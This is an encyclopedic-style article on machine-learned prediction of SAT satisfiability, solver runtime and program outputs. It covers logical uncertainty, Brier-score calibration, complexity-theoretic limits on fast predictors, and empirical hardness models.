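# Machine-learned prediction of satisfiability, solver runtime and program outputs

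## Probabilities for facts that a computation would settle

A computational fact is a statement that a finite computation would settle, such as "this formula is satisfiable" or "this program prints 7". Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have trained statistical models to predict such facts from examples, without first doing the computation. Much of the work has been on three questions: whether a logical formula has a solution, how long a search program will take to find out, and what a piece of code will print. The models often do better than chance, and some attach a probability to each prediction. These probabilities are slightly odd because the answers are not random, and a reasoner with enough time could work them out without further observations. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, due to limited computation, is usually called *logical uncertainty*.

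Here is a small case of each question. The formula

$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (a \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c)$$

has three variables, each of which can be true or false (∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"). Is there a way to set them that makes the whole formula true? Next, take MiniSat, a program that looks for such settings by search. How long will it run on this formula? And what does the following program print?

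```
n = 27
steps = 0
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3*n + 1
    steps = steps + 1
print(steps)
```

The program halves even numbers, turns an odd number n into 3n + 1, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. A reader new to the program can tell at once that the output is a positive whole number, and might bet that it is less than 1,000, but has to work through the loop to get the exact answer, 111. The runtime question has an equally definite answer once one fixes the machine and, for a solver that makes random choices, the seed of its random number generator. If one counts the solver's steps instead of seconds, the answer no longer depends on the machine.

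### Satisfiability and random 3-SAT

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) defines the standard terms. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula in clause form joins clauses with "and". An assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists, and 3-SAT is the version in which every clause has exactly three literals.

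Each clause of the example rules out one of the eight possible assignments. The first, for instance, rules out setting all three variables to false. Together the four clauses rule out four assignments, and the other four satisfy the formula, so it is satisfiable. Listing every assignment quickly becomes infeasible as variables are added, since 600 variables have about 4 × 10^180 possible assignments.

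Solvers therefore search for a satisfying assignment. On the example, a solver of MiniSat's type might first try setting a to true. This satisfies the first and third clauses and leaves (b ∨ ¬c) and (¬b ∨ c). The solver might then set b to false, which forces c to be false and satisfies both remaining clauses. When the values it has tried lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies which of them caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backs up. A *complete* solver can also prove that no satisfying assignment exists. This requires accounting for the whole space of assignments, whereas a single satisfying assignment is a *certificate*, evidence that anyone can check quickly by reading through the clauses.

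Much of the research on prediction uses random formulas. *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition* (Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2012) generates them in the common way, with a fixed number of variables and clauses. Each clause contains three different variables picked at random, and each variable is negated with probability one half. Whether such a formula is satisfiable depends mostly on the ratio of clauses to variables. At low ratios almost every formula has many solutions, and at high ratios almost every formula has none. The change between them, called a *phase transition*, occurs near 4.26 clauses per variable and is more abrupt when there are more variables. The ratio at which half the formulas are satisfiable falls slightly as the number of variables grows. The paper uses an equation fitted to earlier experiments, c = 4.258v + 58.26v^(−2/3) for v variables and c clauses, which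 gives a ratio of 4.285 for 100 variables and 4.259 for 600.

Mathematicians have proved less than the experiments suggest. Methods from statistical physics predict a threshold near 4.267 for very large formulas, but Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, explains that it is still not known whether the transition for 3-SAT settles at a fixed ratio. Earlier work proved that random formulas below a ratio of 3.52 are almost surely satisfiable. Vorobyev's preprint claims that they are almost surely unsatisfiable at 4.268, where the best previous bound was about 4.49, and includes a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

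Solvers have the most trouble near the transition. With 75 variables, Zhang and colleagues found that the median number of guesses MiniSat makes peaks near 4.26 clauses per variable, then falls. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) shows the same peak in MiniSat's running time. Intuitively, formulas with few clauses have many solutions to find, and formulas with many clauses lead to contradictions early. Formulas in between give the search little of either advantage. Xu and colleagues timed a complete solver on formulas at the transition. Its median run was too short to time at 100 variables and took ten hours at 600. Beyond 200 variables, each additional 25 multiplied the median time by about 2.3.

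The transition is also a good place to test whether a predictor uses more than the ratio of clauses to variables. Far from the transition, the ratio is enough. A random formula with two clauses per variable, for example, is almost certainly satisfiable, so a predictor can be right without examining the clauses. At the ratio where half of random formulas are satisfiable, a predictor that does better than chance must be using information about the particular formula.

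### Why the axioms leave only 0 and 1

The standard axioms of probability rule out a probability of 0.7 for "this formula is satisfiable", along with every other value strictly between 0 and 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) makes the argument with a digit of π, and it also applies to the short program above. The axioms give a logical certainty such as 1 + 1 = 2 a probability of 1, and they require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. The program's output of 111 follows from arithmetic and the rules of the programming language, so "1 + 1 = 2" cannot consistently be true while "the program prints 111" is false. The first statement therefore implies the second, so the second must also have probability 1 and every other output must have probability 0, however long the loop takes to run.

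Someone whose beliefs obey the axioms of probability knows all the logical consequences of those beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this property *logical omniscience* and regard it as close to the core of classical Bayesian rationality. No physical reasoner has it. An engineer who has one hour, and a formula that may take a solver ten, still has to decide whether to start the run, and it doesn't help to know that the probability is either 0 or 1 without knowing which.

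MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can have a clear meaning for unproved statements. A person can state the odds at which they would bet on such a statement, just as they can for rain tomorrow. Whether such odds can be rational is harder to say. On the best-known defence of the probability axioms, odds are irrational if they allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner does not know can construct such a set, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. This seems a good reason to weaken the requirement. Their proposal, logical induction, requires only that no efficient betting strategy can win without limit.

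Another repair is to suspend the rule about implication until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction but doesn't determine the starting probabilities. For those, one of the standards that Garrabrant and colleagues list is that when a reasoner knows nothing that bears directly on a statement, its probability should match the rate at which similar statements are true. For example, a digit of π that nobody has computed gets a 10 percent chance of being a 7. The proposal depends heavily on which statements count as similar (philosophers call this the reference-class problem), but it is also a fair description of what a machine-learned predictor does. Training amounts to estimating how often the answer was "satisfiable" among past formulas that resemble the new one in the respects the model can measure.

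MacFie adds that such a predictor should be judged by its average performance over an *instance distribution*, the source from which the test questions come. A single formula cannot separate good methods from lucky ones, because the best possible output is the true answer, and some trivial program always prints that answer, even if no one can identify the program. Performance on the worst input is also a poor standard, because no method can beat always answering 1/2 unless it solves the problem exactly. The randomness in "0.7" comes from drawing the formula from the instance distribution.

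### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Meteorologists developed most of the tools for grading probabilities. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the claims given a probability of 70 percent turn out true. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency is calibrated but gives no information about the case at hand. Such a forecaster has no *resolution*, which is the degree to which a forecaster's probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

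The Brier score puts the two together. If $p_t$ is the probability given to claim $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the score over N claims is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t - p_t)^2 .$$

A score of zero is perfect, and lower is better. (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the errors for both outcomes, so its scores are twice as large.) Suppose a share y of the claims in a group is true. A forecaster who gives each claim probability x has an expected score of y(1 − x)² + (1 − y)x². This is smallest exactly when x = y, so the score rewards honest forecasts. Scores with this property are called *strictly proper*.

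Now sort the forecasts by the value stated. Say the value $P_k$ occurs $n_k$ times, a share $f_k$ of those claims is true, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of true claims overall, the base rate. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes out the standard split:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base-rate variance}}$$

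The reliability term is a penalty that is zero for a calibrated forecaster and grows with every mismatch between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. The last term depends only on the questions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses the names miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty for the same three terms.

On balanced instances, such as random 3-SAT at the transition, the base-rate variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A constant forecast of 0.5 has no reliability penalty and no resolution, so it scores 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who gives 0.7 for half of the formulas and 0.3 for the other half does better. Each group lies 0.2 from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and the score is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The table lists some variants.

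| Forecaster, on balanced instances | Accuracy | Reliability penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 or 0.3, calibrated | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Same guesses, stated as 0.95 or 0.05 | 70% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.2725 |
| Same guesses, stated as 1 or 0 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Certain and right on 40% of formulas, 0.5 on the rest | 70% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
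| Certain and right every time | 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Four of the six forecasters have the same accuracy, but their scores range from 0.15 to 0.30, and two of them do worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. The calibrated forecaster in the second row, whose 70 percent accuracy is spread evenly over the instances, gets only 16 percent of the way from the constant forecast's score to a perfect score.

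Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor resolution. Siegert shows that the reliability penalty equals the improvement from replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed for it, so relabelling 0.95 as 0.7 and 0.05 as 0.3 lowers the third forecaster's score from 0.2725 to 0.21. Relabelling does not improve resolution, as Zhu and Ebert stress in their notes on forecast verification. A forecaster who cannot tell two groups of formulas apart needs better information or more computation.

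### Accuracy, confidence and a change of source

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no questions answered correctly, can greatly overstate a predictor's ability when most of the questions have the same answer. Zhang and colleagues found language models that had high conventional scores but classified nearly every formula as satisfiable. They therefore tested models on pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model got both right.

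A model's confidence is the number it outputs about its own answer, and this number may not behave like a probability. Xu and colleagues used a decision forest, a collection of 99 simple classifiers that vote, and took the share of votes for "satisfiable" as its confidence. The forest was almost always correct when the vote was lopsided, and correct about half the time when it was close. This shows only that confidence rises with accuracy. Calibration would also require that, for example, about 70 percent of the formulas with 70 percent of the votes are satisfiable.

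A predictor is calibrated only relative to a source of instances, so it can lose calibration under *distribution shift*, a difference between the instances a model learned from and those it is later given. Suppose the forecaster who says 0.7 or 0.3 moves, unchanged, from balanced formulas to a source where 90 percent are satisfiable. Suppose also that satisfiable formulas still get 0.7, and unsatisfiable ones 0.3, as often as before. By Bayes' theorem, the formulas that get 0.7 are now satisfiable 95 percent of the time, and those that get 0.3 are satisfiable 79 percent of the time.

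Some shifts between training and test data do not reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained a forest on 100-variable formulas and found it about as accurate on formulas of up to 600 variables, though the change was mild because they kept every size at its own halfway point and rescaled the model's inputs for each. Hazra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models trained on one collection of logic problems failed on problems from outside it, even though ordinary algorithms solve that class of problems quickly.

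A satisfiability predictor can be judged like a weather forecast, by whether about seven in ten of the formulas it gives a 70 percent chance of being satisfiable turn out to be so. To handle logical uncertainty well, it should also meet two other standards. First, a formula, unlike a day's weather, already contains everything needed to settle the question, so further computation should be able to move the probability towards the truth without new data. Second, the probabilities should respect the logical relations between formulas. Adding a clause can only remove solutions, so the longer formula should never get a higher probability of being satisfiable than the shorter one. A predictor with an excellent Brier score over thousands of unrelated formulas might still get such a pair the wrong way round.

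## What theory says a fast predictor cannot know

A predictor is useful only if it answers sooner than the computation it replaces. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and other resources problems require, sets limits on what such a predictor can achieve. It counts an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of length n (*polynomial time*). Most of the limits depend on conjectures that researchers widely believe but nobody has proved. They also describe only what happens as inputs grow without bound. As *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out, a large enough table of stored answers is always right at any single input length, so theorems of this kind cannot rule out a good predictor for formulas with exactly 100 variables.

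### Worst cases and average cases

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast algorithms can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a fast algorithm can check. SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that it belongs to NP and that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. If P differs from NP, as most researchers expect, every fast predictor of satisfiability gets some formulas wrong.

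This leaves open how many formulas it gets wrong, and whether anyone would come across them. Both depend on the distribution of instances, so *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) studies problems paired with distributions, which complexity theorists call distributional decision problems. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP makes any NP problem hard on average when its instances are easy to generate, so even if P ≠ NP, fast algorithms might succeed on nearly every instance that people can produce.

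Kosoy's opening example shows how a little computation can improve a guess. A friend offers a bet on whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. About one in 16 numbers of that size is prime (the prime number theorem gives 1/ln 7614829 ≈ 0.063). The number is odd, which doubles the chance. It is not a multiple of 3, which multiplies the chance by 3/2, or of 5, which multiplies it by 5/4. Together these raise the chance to about 24 percent, or 22 percent with Kosoy's rounding. More arithmetic shows that the number is 271 × 28099, so it is not prime.

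### Facts that no fast predictor can guess

If the assumptions behind modern cryptography hold, then for some facts no fast test changes the probability at all. A function f is *one-way* if a fast algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but no fast algorithm given f(x) has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. ("Negligible" means shrinking faster than one over any power of the input length.) Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and such a proof would also prove that P ≠ NP.

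Even when f is one-way, f(x) may reveal part of x. A *hard-core predicate* is a yes-or-no property of x that is easy to compute from x, but that no fast algorithm given only f(x) can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* presents the theorem that a small change gives any one-way function such a property. The modified function takes x and a random string r of the same length, and outputs the pair (f(x), r). The hidden property is whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1. If x = 1011 and r = 0110, then r picks out the second and third digits of x, which are 0 and 1. They contain one 1, so the answer is yes.

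This is easy to turn into a question about satisfiability. Suppose f never gives two inputs the same output, so that f(x) and r determine the answer. (Other one-way functions lead to equally unpredictable questions by a longer construction.) One can then write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some x produces the given output and has the odd count. Anyone can generate as many of these formulas as they like, with known answers, by choosing x and r first, and about half will be satisfiable. These examples don't help a machine learner, because fast training followed by fast prediction is itself a fast algorithm, so its guess about the next formula is no better than a coin flip.

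The best credence a fast predictor can give such a formula is therefore 0.5. Suppose a fast predictor had a Brier score of 0.25 − ε, slightly better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast of 0.5. We could turn its forecast p into a guess by answering "satisfiable" with probability p and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. The chance of guessing wrong on a particular formula is then |y − p|, where y is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score is the average of (y − p)², and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average chance of a wrong guess is at most √(0.25 − ε), which is at most 0.5 − ε. The guesses would be right at least 0.5 + ε of the time, which the definition of a hard-core predicate rules out unless ε is negligible.

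Kosoy calls the constant 1/2 an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* for this problem, meaning that no other fast algorithm has a mean squared error more than negligibly lower. Under some technical conditions, Kosoy proves that optimal estimators are calibrated in the limit of large instances, so on the hard-core predicate the predictor loses its resolution but stays calibrated. For problems where one can sample instances together with their answers, Kosoy also shows how to build an estimator that is optimal in a somewhat weaker sense. The method tries every program up to a certain length on the samples and keeps the one with the lowest squared error. Real training has the same aim, but it searches a much narrower set of programs and is not guaranteed to find the best one.

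This argument uses formulas that hide cryptographic secrets. It does not suggest that 0.5 is the best credence a fast predictor can give for ordinary random 3-SAT, where the decision forest of Xu and colleagues beat chance even at the phase transition.

The best-known conjecture about random 3-SAT concerns refuting formulas rather than guessing whether they are satisfiable. To refute a formula is to declare it unsatisfiable with no risk of error. In 2002 the computer scientist Uriel Feige proposed that no fast algorithm can refute most random formulas with Δ clauses per variable, however large the constant Δ. *Optimal Testing for Planted Satisfiability Problems* (2014) quotes the hypothesis in full.

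At these densities, a predictor that always guesses "unsatisfiable" is almost always right. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so with n variables and 20n clauses the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ × (7/8)²⁰ⁿ, or about 0.14ⁿ. For 100 variables, the chance that the formula is satisfiable is therefore below 10⁻⁸⁵. If Feige is right, no fast algorithm can prove that most of these formulas are unsatisfiable.

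The evidence for the hypothesis is that many methods fail. According to *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (2021), all known fast refutation algorithms need about n^1.5 clauses, far more than any fixed multiple of n. At about n^1.4 clauses, short refutations almost always exist, but nobody knows how to find them quickly. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) proves the hypothesis for algorithms that use the clauses only through statistical averages. Solvers like MiniSat rely on a proof system called resolution, and *Random CNFs are Hard for Cutting Planes* (2017) explains that when refutations in a proof system must be very long, every complete solver built on that system is slow. Researchers have proved that random formulas need very long refutations in resolution and some other weak systems.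 A proof of the full hypothesis would establish more than P ≠ NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan note in *Average-Case Complexity* that it would give an NP problem, with easily generated instances, that is hard on average for fast algorithms that never answer wrongly.

### Formulas that a network cannot tell apart

Another limit comes from how a predictor processes its input. A *graph neural network*, the usual choice for learned SAT prediction, takes the formula as a graph with a node for every literal and every clause. Lines connect each clause to its literals, and a second kind of line connects each literal to its negation. Each node holds a list of numbers, and nodes of the same kind start with the same list. In every round, each node combines its numbers with its neighbours' numbers, using a learned rule that ignores the neighbours' order. After the last round, the network pools all the nodes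 into one score. NeuroSAT, the best-known satisfiability predictor, works this way.

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, an older procedure for comparing graphs, sets a limit on what these networks can do. The test starts by giving all literal nodes one colour and all clause nodes another. In each round, it recolours the nodes so that two nodes of the same colour still match only if they have the same number of neighbours of each colour, counting the two kinds of line separately. It stops when a round splits no colour further. If two graphs end up with the same number of nodes of every colour, the test fails to distinguish them. A standard network must then give both graphs the same score, because nodes of the same colour have received the same messages in every round.

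Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, give a small pair of formulas with this problem. The first has three conditions, x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃, each of which takes two clauses:

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_3)\land(\lnot x_1 \lor x_3)\land(x_1 \lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)\land(x_2 \lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

Setting x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ to false satisfies the first formula. The second formula replaces the last condition with x₂ = x₃, so its last two clauses become (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) and (¬x₂ ∨ x₃). All three variables now have to be equal while x₁ and x₂ differ, so the formula is unsatisfiable. In both formulas, every literal is in exactly two clauses and every clause has exactly two literals, so recolouring never separates one literal from another or one clause from another. Both graphs end with six literal nodes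 of one colour and six clause nodes of another, and the network has to give them the same score, however it was trained.

If each clause is drawn as a link between its two literals, the satisfiable formula forms a single ring of six literals, while the unsatisfiable one forms two rings of three. Every link needs a true literal on at least one end. In the ring of six, it is enough to make every second literal true. A ring of three needs two true literals, so the two rings need four, but three variables supply only three. Because all the nodes look alike, exchanging messages with neighbours cannot reveal how long a node's ring is.

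If the two formulas appear equally often, the network can do no better than give both a probability of 0.5. That is also the best probability to give for a hard-core predicate, but here a person can work out both answers in under a minute.

More powerful networks compare groups of k nodes instead of single nodes, which corresponds to a k-dimensional version of the test. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that no fixed k is enough. For every k there are two 3-SAT formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that the k-dimensional test cannot distinguish, and their size is only proportional to k. Both formulas are built from a set of points joined by lines. The first is satisfiable if every line can be given a direction so that an even number of lines leaves each point. Since every line leaves exactly one point, this is possible only if the total number of lines is even. The second formula is the same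 except that one line must leave both of its ends or neither, which changes the total by one and so changes whether the formula is satisfiable. Examining any small part of a formula does not reveal whether it contains such a line. Fixing some variables first, as a solver would, may not help either, even if their number is proportional to the formula's size.

Peltonen and Wattenhofer stress that this limit is separate from computational hardness, and the families of formulas they study bear this out.

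| Family | Difficulty of solving | What the test distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Regular: three literals in each clause, each literal in three clauses | NP-complete | No two formulas with the same number of variables |
| Planar: the graph can lie flat with no lines crossing | NP-complete | Every formula, at dimension 4 |
| Twisted pairs | Easy, by counting the lines | Neither formula from its partner, even at dimension n |
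| Random | Hard near the phase transition | Almost every formula |

On regular formulas, a standard network must give the same output for all formulas of the same size, so its best forecast is the base rate, which has no resolution. On planar formulas, a network with the power of the four-dimensional test has all the information it needs, but using that information would still require solving an NP-complete problem.

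The proof for random formulas applies to formulas extracted from a random graph that shows which literals occur together, not to ordinary random 3-SAT. It shows that for n literals, the probability of success is at least 1 − n^(−1/7) once n is large enough. The bound on failure falls to 10 percent only at ten million literals.

For ordinary random 3-SAT, the evidence is experimental. Peltonen and Wattenhofer took satisfiable formulas, forced all literals of the same colour to have the same truth value, and used a solver to check whether a solution remained. On random 3-SAT, one almost always did after three rounds of recolouring. Of 448 satisfiable instances from recent solver competitions, which include industrial problems and puzzles designed to be difficult, only 234 still had a solution. For the others, no standard network could output a satisfying assignment. A network might still correctly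 classify them as satisfiable, since an error is unavoidable only if the source also contains an unsatisfiable formula with the same colours.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Language models are limited in how many *serial steps* they can perform, meaning operations that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and process them all in parallel through a fixed sequence of layers. A longer text adds tokens but no layers. If the model has to answer immediately, it performs the same number of serial steps for a program that runs for ten steps as for one that runs for a million.

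TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their size grows polynomially with the input's length. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", and can take any number of inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* why a transformer that answers immediately falls within TC⁰. The hardest part of a layer is averaging n numbers, and a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates can do this if each number has only about log n bits. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so replacing each layer with such a circuit gives a circuit whose depth is also fixed.

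Circuits in TC⁰ can count, sort, multiply and divide, but they seem unable to follow a long series of changes in which the order matters. To study this, He and colleagues use rearrangements of five objects, limited to the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce (the group A₅). The task is to find the combined effect of a list of n rearrangements. One can apply them one at a time, or finish in about log₂ n rounds by combining neighbours in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Circuits whose depth grows like log n define the class NC¹. If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, as most researchers believe, no fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size solves the task for every list. A proof that the two classes differ is a long way off. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains everything in P.

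For this task, hardness in the worst case implies hardness on average. Given any list g₁, …, gₙ, one can choose random rearrangements h₀, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new list is completely random. When it is multiplied out, each inner h cancels its own inverse, which leaves h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂⋯gₙ)hₙ, and undoing the two outer factors gives the original answer. So a circuit that did noticeably better than chance on random lists could solve any list, by randomizing it many times and comparing the results. He and colleagues call the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on a task the *ceiling*, and here it is 1/60 plus a negligible amount. Once the lists are long enough, a transformer that must answer immediately can do essentially no better than assigning each outcome a probability of 1/60, although an ordinary laptop finds the answer almost instantly.

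Written intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, lift this limit. Each new token starts another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use the tokens already written. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer with about log n steps is still within TC⁰, but with polynomially many, an idealised version can solve exactly the problems in P. In the proof, the transformer writes a log of another computer's run, one step at a time, and looks back through the log to find what that computer last stored in each place. Even so, if P ≠ NP, a chain of polynomial length is too short to decide every SAT instance, and hard-core predicates are as unpredictable as before.

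He and colleagues tested the effect on small transformers. Those that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement were right at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler or other text that carried no results, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, against 1.7 percent for guessing. Filler adds positions, but the network processes them in parallel, so it adds no serial steps. Without notes, the longest list a transformer could follow depended heavily on its depth. Transformers with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110.

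A predictor can also score far below the ceiling. He and colleagues described the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are openly available language models. Without writing out steps, the models scored at most 3 percent, even on lists of four rearrangements. They did equally badly on two other groups of 60 elements for which the ceiling is 100 percent. The models had not learned to do the task in one pass. Lack of depth cannot explain the low scores, since a two-layer network can follow eight rearrangements.

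### Programs that may never stop

A finite computation would settle any of the questions so far. Whether a program eventually stops, or *halts*, is harder, because running a program can show that it halts but never that it will run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every program. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture, and the result holds however much time the algorithm has. Suppose some program H could always answer correctly. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

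Like NP-completeness, undecidability is a statement about the worst case. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) give a fast method that decides whether a program halts for a share of programs approaching 100 percent as the programs get larger. Their programs are random instruction tables for a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, and their tape has a left end. At first the head moves left and right at random, and with a large table it will almost surely fall off the left end before the machine repeats a state. Simulating a machine with n states for n steps is therefore enough in almost every case. The method works because almost all of these random programs crash early, so we can infer little from it about programs that people write.

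*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) studies how long one must wait until all but a given fraction of the halting programs up to some length have stopped. The answer involves the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any function a program can compute, so a guesser has no general way to calculate how long to wait for a given error rate. One can still estimate a cutoff from observed running times. *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021) describes running a finite set of programs, recording when they stop, and treating any program that outlasts nearly all of them as very unlikely ever to halt.

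A forecast that a program will never halt is hard to grade. It is proved wrong if the program halts, but if it is right, we may never be able to confirm it. Kosoy similarly points out that we can say in advance how long it will take to settle whether 7614829 is prime, but a bet that there are no odd perfect numbers might never pay out. Asking whether a program halts within a million steps avoids this problem, because we can run it for that many steps and check.

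*Computable Model Discovery* also cites observations by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler that hard cases of the halting problem are rare in practice, although this depends on how one encodes the programs. No theorem could establish that, because a theorem about average performance has to specify where its instances come from, such as random instruction tables or the hidden bits of a one-way function. Nobody has a comparable mathematical description of the formulas chip designers produce or the programs people write, so researchers have to measure how well a fast predictor can do on them.

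## Regression models that predict solver runtime

Researchers used statistics to predict an algorithm's runtime long before they tried to predict its answer. The usual tool is *regression*, which fits a formula that predicts one number from others. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) traces the practice back to at least the mid-1990s, when it helped to choose between versions of library code for parallel computers. It was not obvious that regression would work for NP-complete problems, because a solver may need a fraction of a second for one formula and hours for another of the same size, and theory explains little of the difference.

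In 2002, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham used regression to predict solver runtime on combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of goods and the seller looks for the most valuable set of bids that don't overlap. Finding that set is hard in the worst case, but they predicted the runtimes of several solvers accurately on many kinds of auction. They tried several regression methods and settled on one of the simplest. Nudelman, Leyton-Brown and three colleagues applied the method to SAT in 2004.

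An *empirical hardness model* is a statistical model that predicts a solver's runtime from *instance features*, which are numerical descriptions of an instance that are quick to compute, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. To build one, a researcher runs the solver on many instances from some source and records the runtimes, stopping any run that exceeds a cap. The researcher then computes the features of each instance and fits a function that predicts the logarithm of the runtime from them. Finally, the researcher tests the function on instances that were not used to fit it.

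The logarithm matters because the runtimes differ so much. Suppose a model predicts 3,240 seconds for a run that takes 3,600, and 10 seconds for a run that takes 0.01. Measured in seconds, the first prediction's squared error is about 1,300 times the second's, even though the first prediction is only 10 percent too low and the second is 1,000 times the actual runtime. In base-10 logarithms the errors are about 0.05 and 3, which better matches what most people would call a good and a bad prediction.

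### What the features measure

Hutter and colleagues describe 138 features for SAT, which they measure after simplifying each formula with a preprocessing program. Some can be worked out by hand. For example, the formula with the clauses (a ∨ b ∨ c), (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), (a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) and (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) has three variables and four clauses. It is balanced, since each variable appears twice negated and twice without negation. Three of the four clauses are Horn clauses, which contain at most one variable that is not negated. Fast algorithms can solve any formula made up entirely of Horn clauses, so the share of them gives a rough idea of how close a formula is to an easy case.

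Other features describe graphs, such as one that links any two variables that share a clause. The features of this graph include how many neighbours the variables have and how far apart they are. In the small formula, every variable is linked to every other.

Another group of features comes from linear programming. Each variable may take any value between 0 and 1, ¬a counts as 1 − a, and the literals in each clause must add up to at least 1. Fast algorithms can solve this relaxed problem, but the solution rarely shows whether the formula is satisfiable, because setting every variable to ½ satisfies the constraint for any clause with two or more literals. The features measure how many variables have whole-number values in the solution and how far the others are from whole numbers.

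*Probing* features come from running algorithms briefly. Two local-search programs, which start from some assignment and keep changing it to satisfy more clauses, run for two seconds each, and the features record how close they come to a solution. A solver that learns clauses from contradictions, as MiniSat does, also runs for two seconds, and the features include the number and length of the clauses it learns. Probing one type of algorithm often helps predict the runtime of another. Another group of features estimates the probability that each variable is true in every satisfying assignment, false in every one, or free to be either, so some of the runtime model's inputs are themselves predictions about the formula's solutions.

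### Ridge regression, Gaussian processes and random forests

*Ridge regression*, the method that Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham chose, predicts the log runtime as a weighted sum of the features. If instance i has features $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{ip}$ and log runtime $y_i$, the weights w are those that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \varepsilon \sum_j w_j^2 .$$

The second term penalises large weights, which makes the fit more stable when several features measure nearly the same thing. A plain weighted sum cannot represent curves or interactions, so researchers usually add products of pairs of features. With 138 features there are 9,591 such products, including squares. Hutter and colleagues therefore select 30 features first, form their pairwise products, and keep at most 20 terms.

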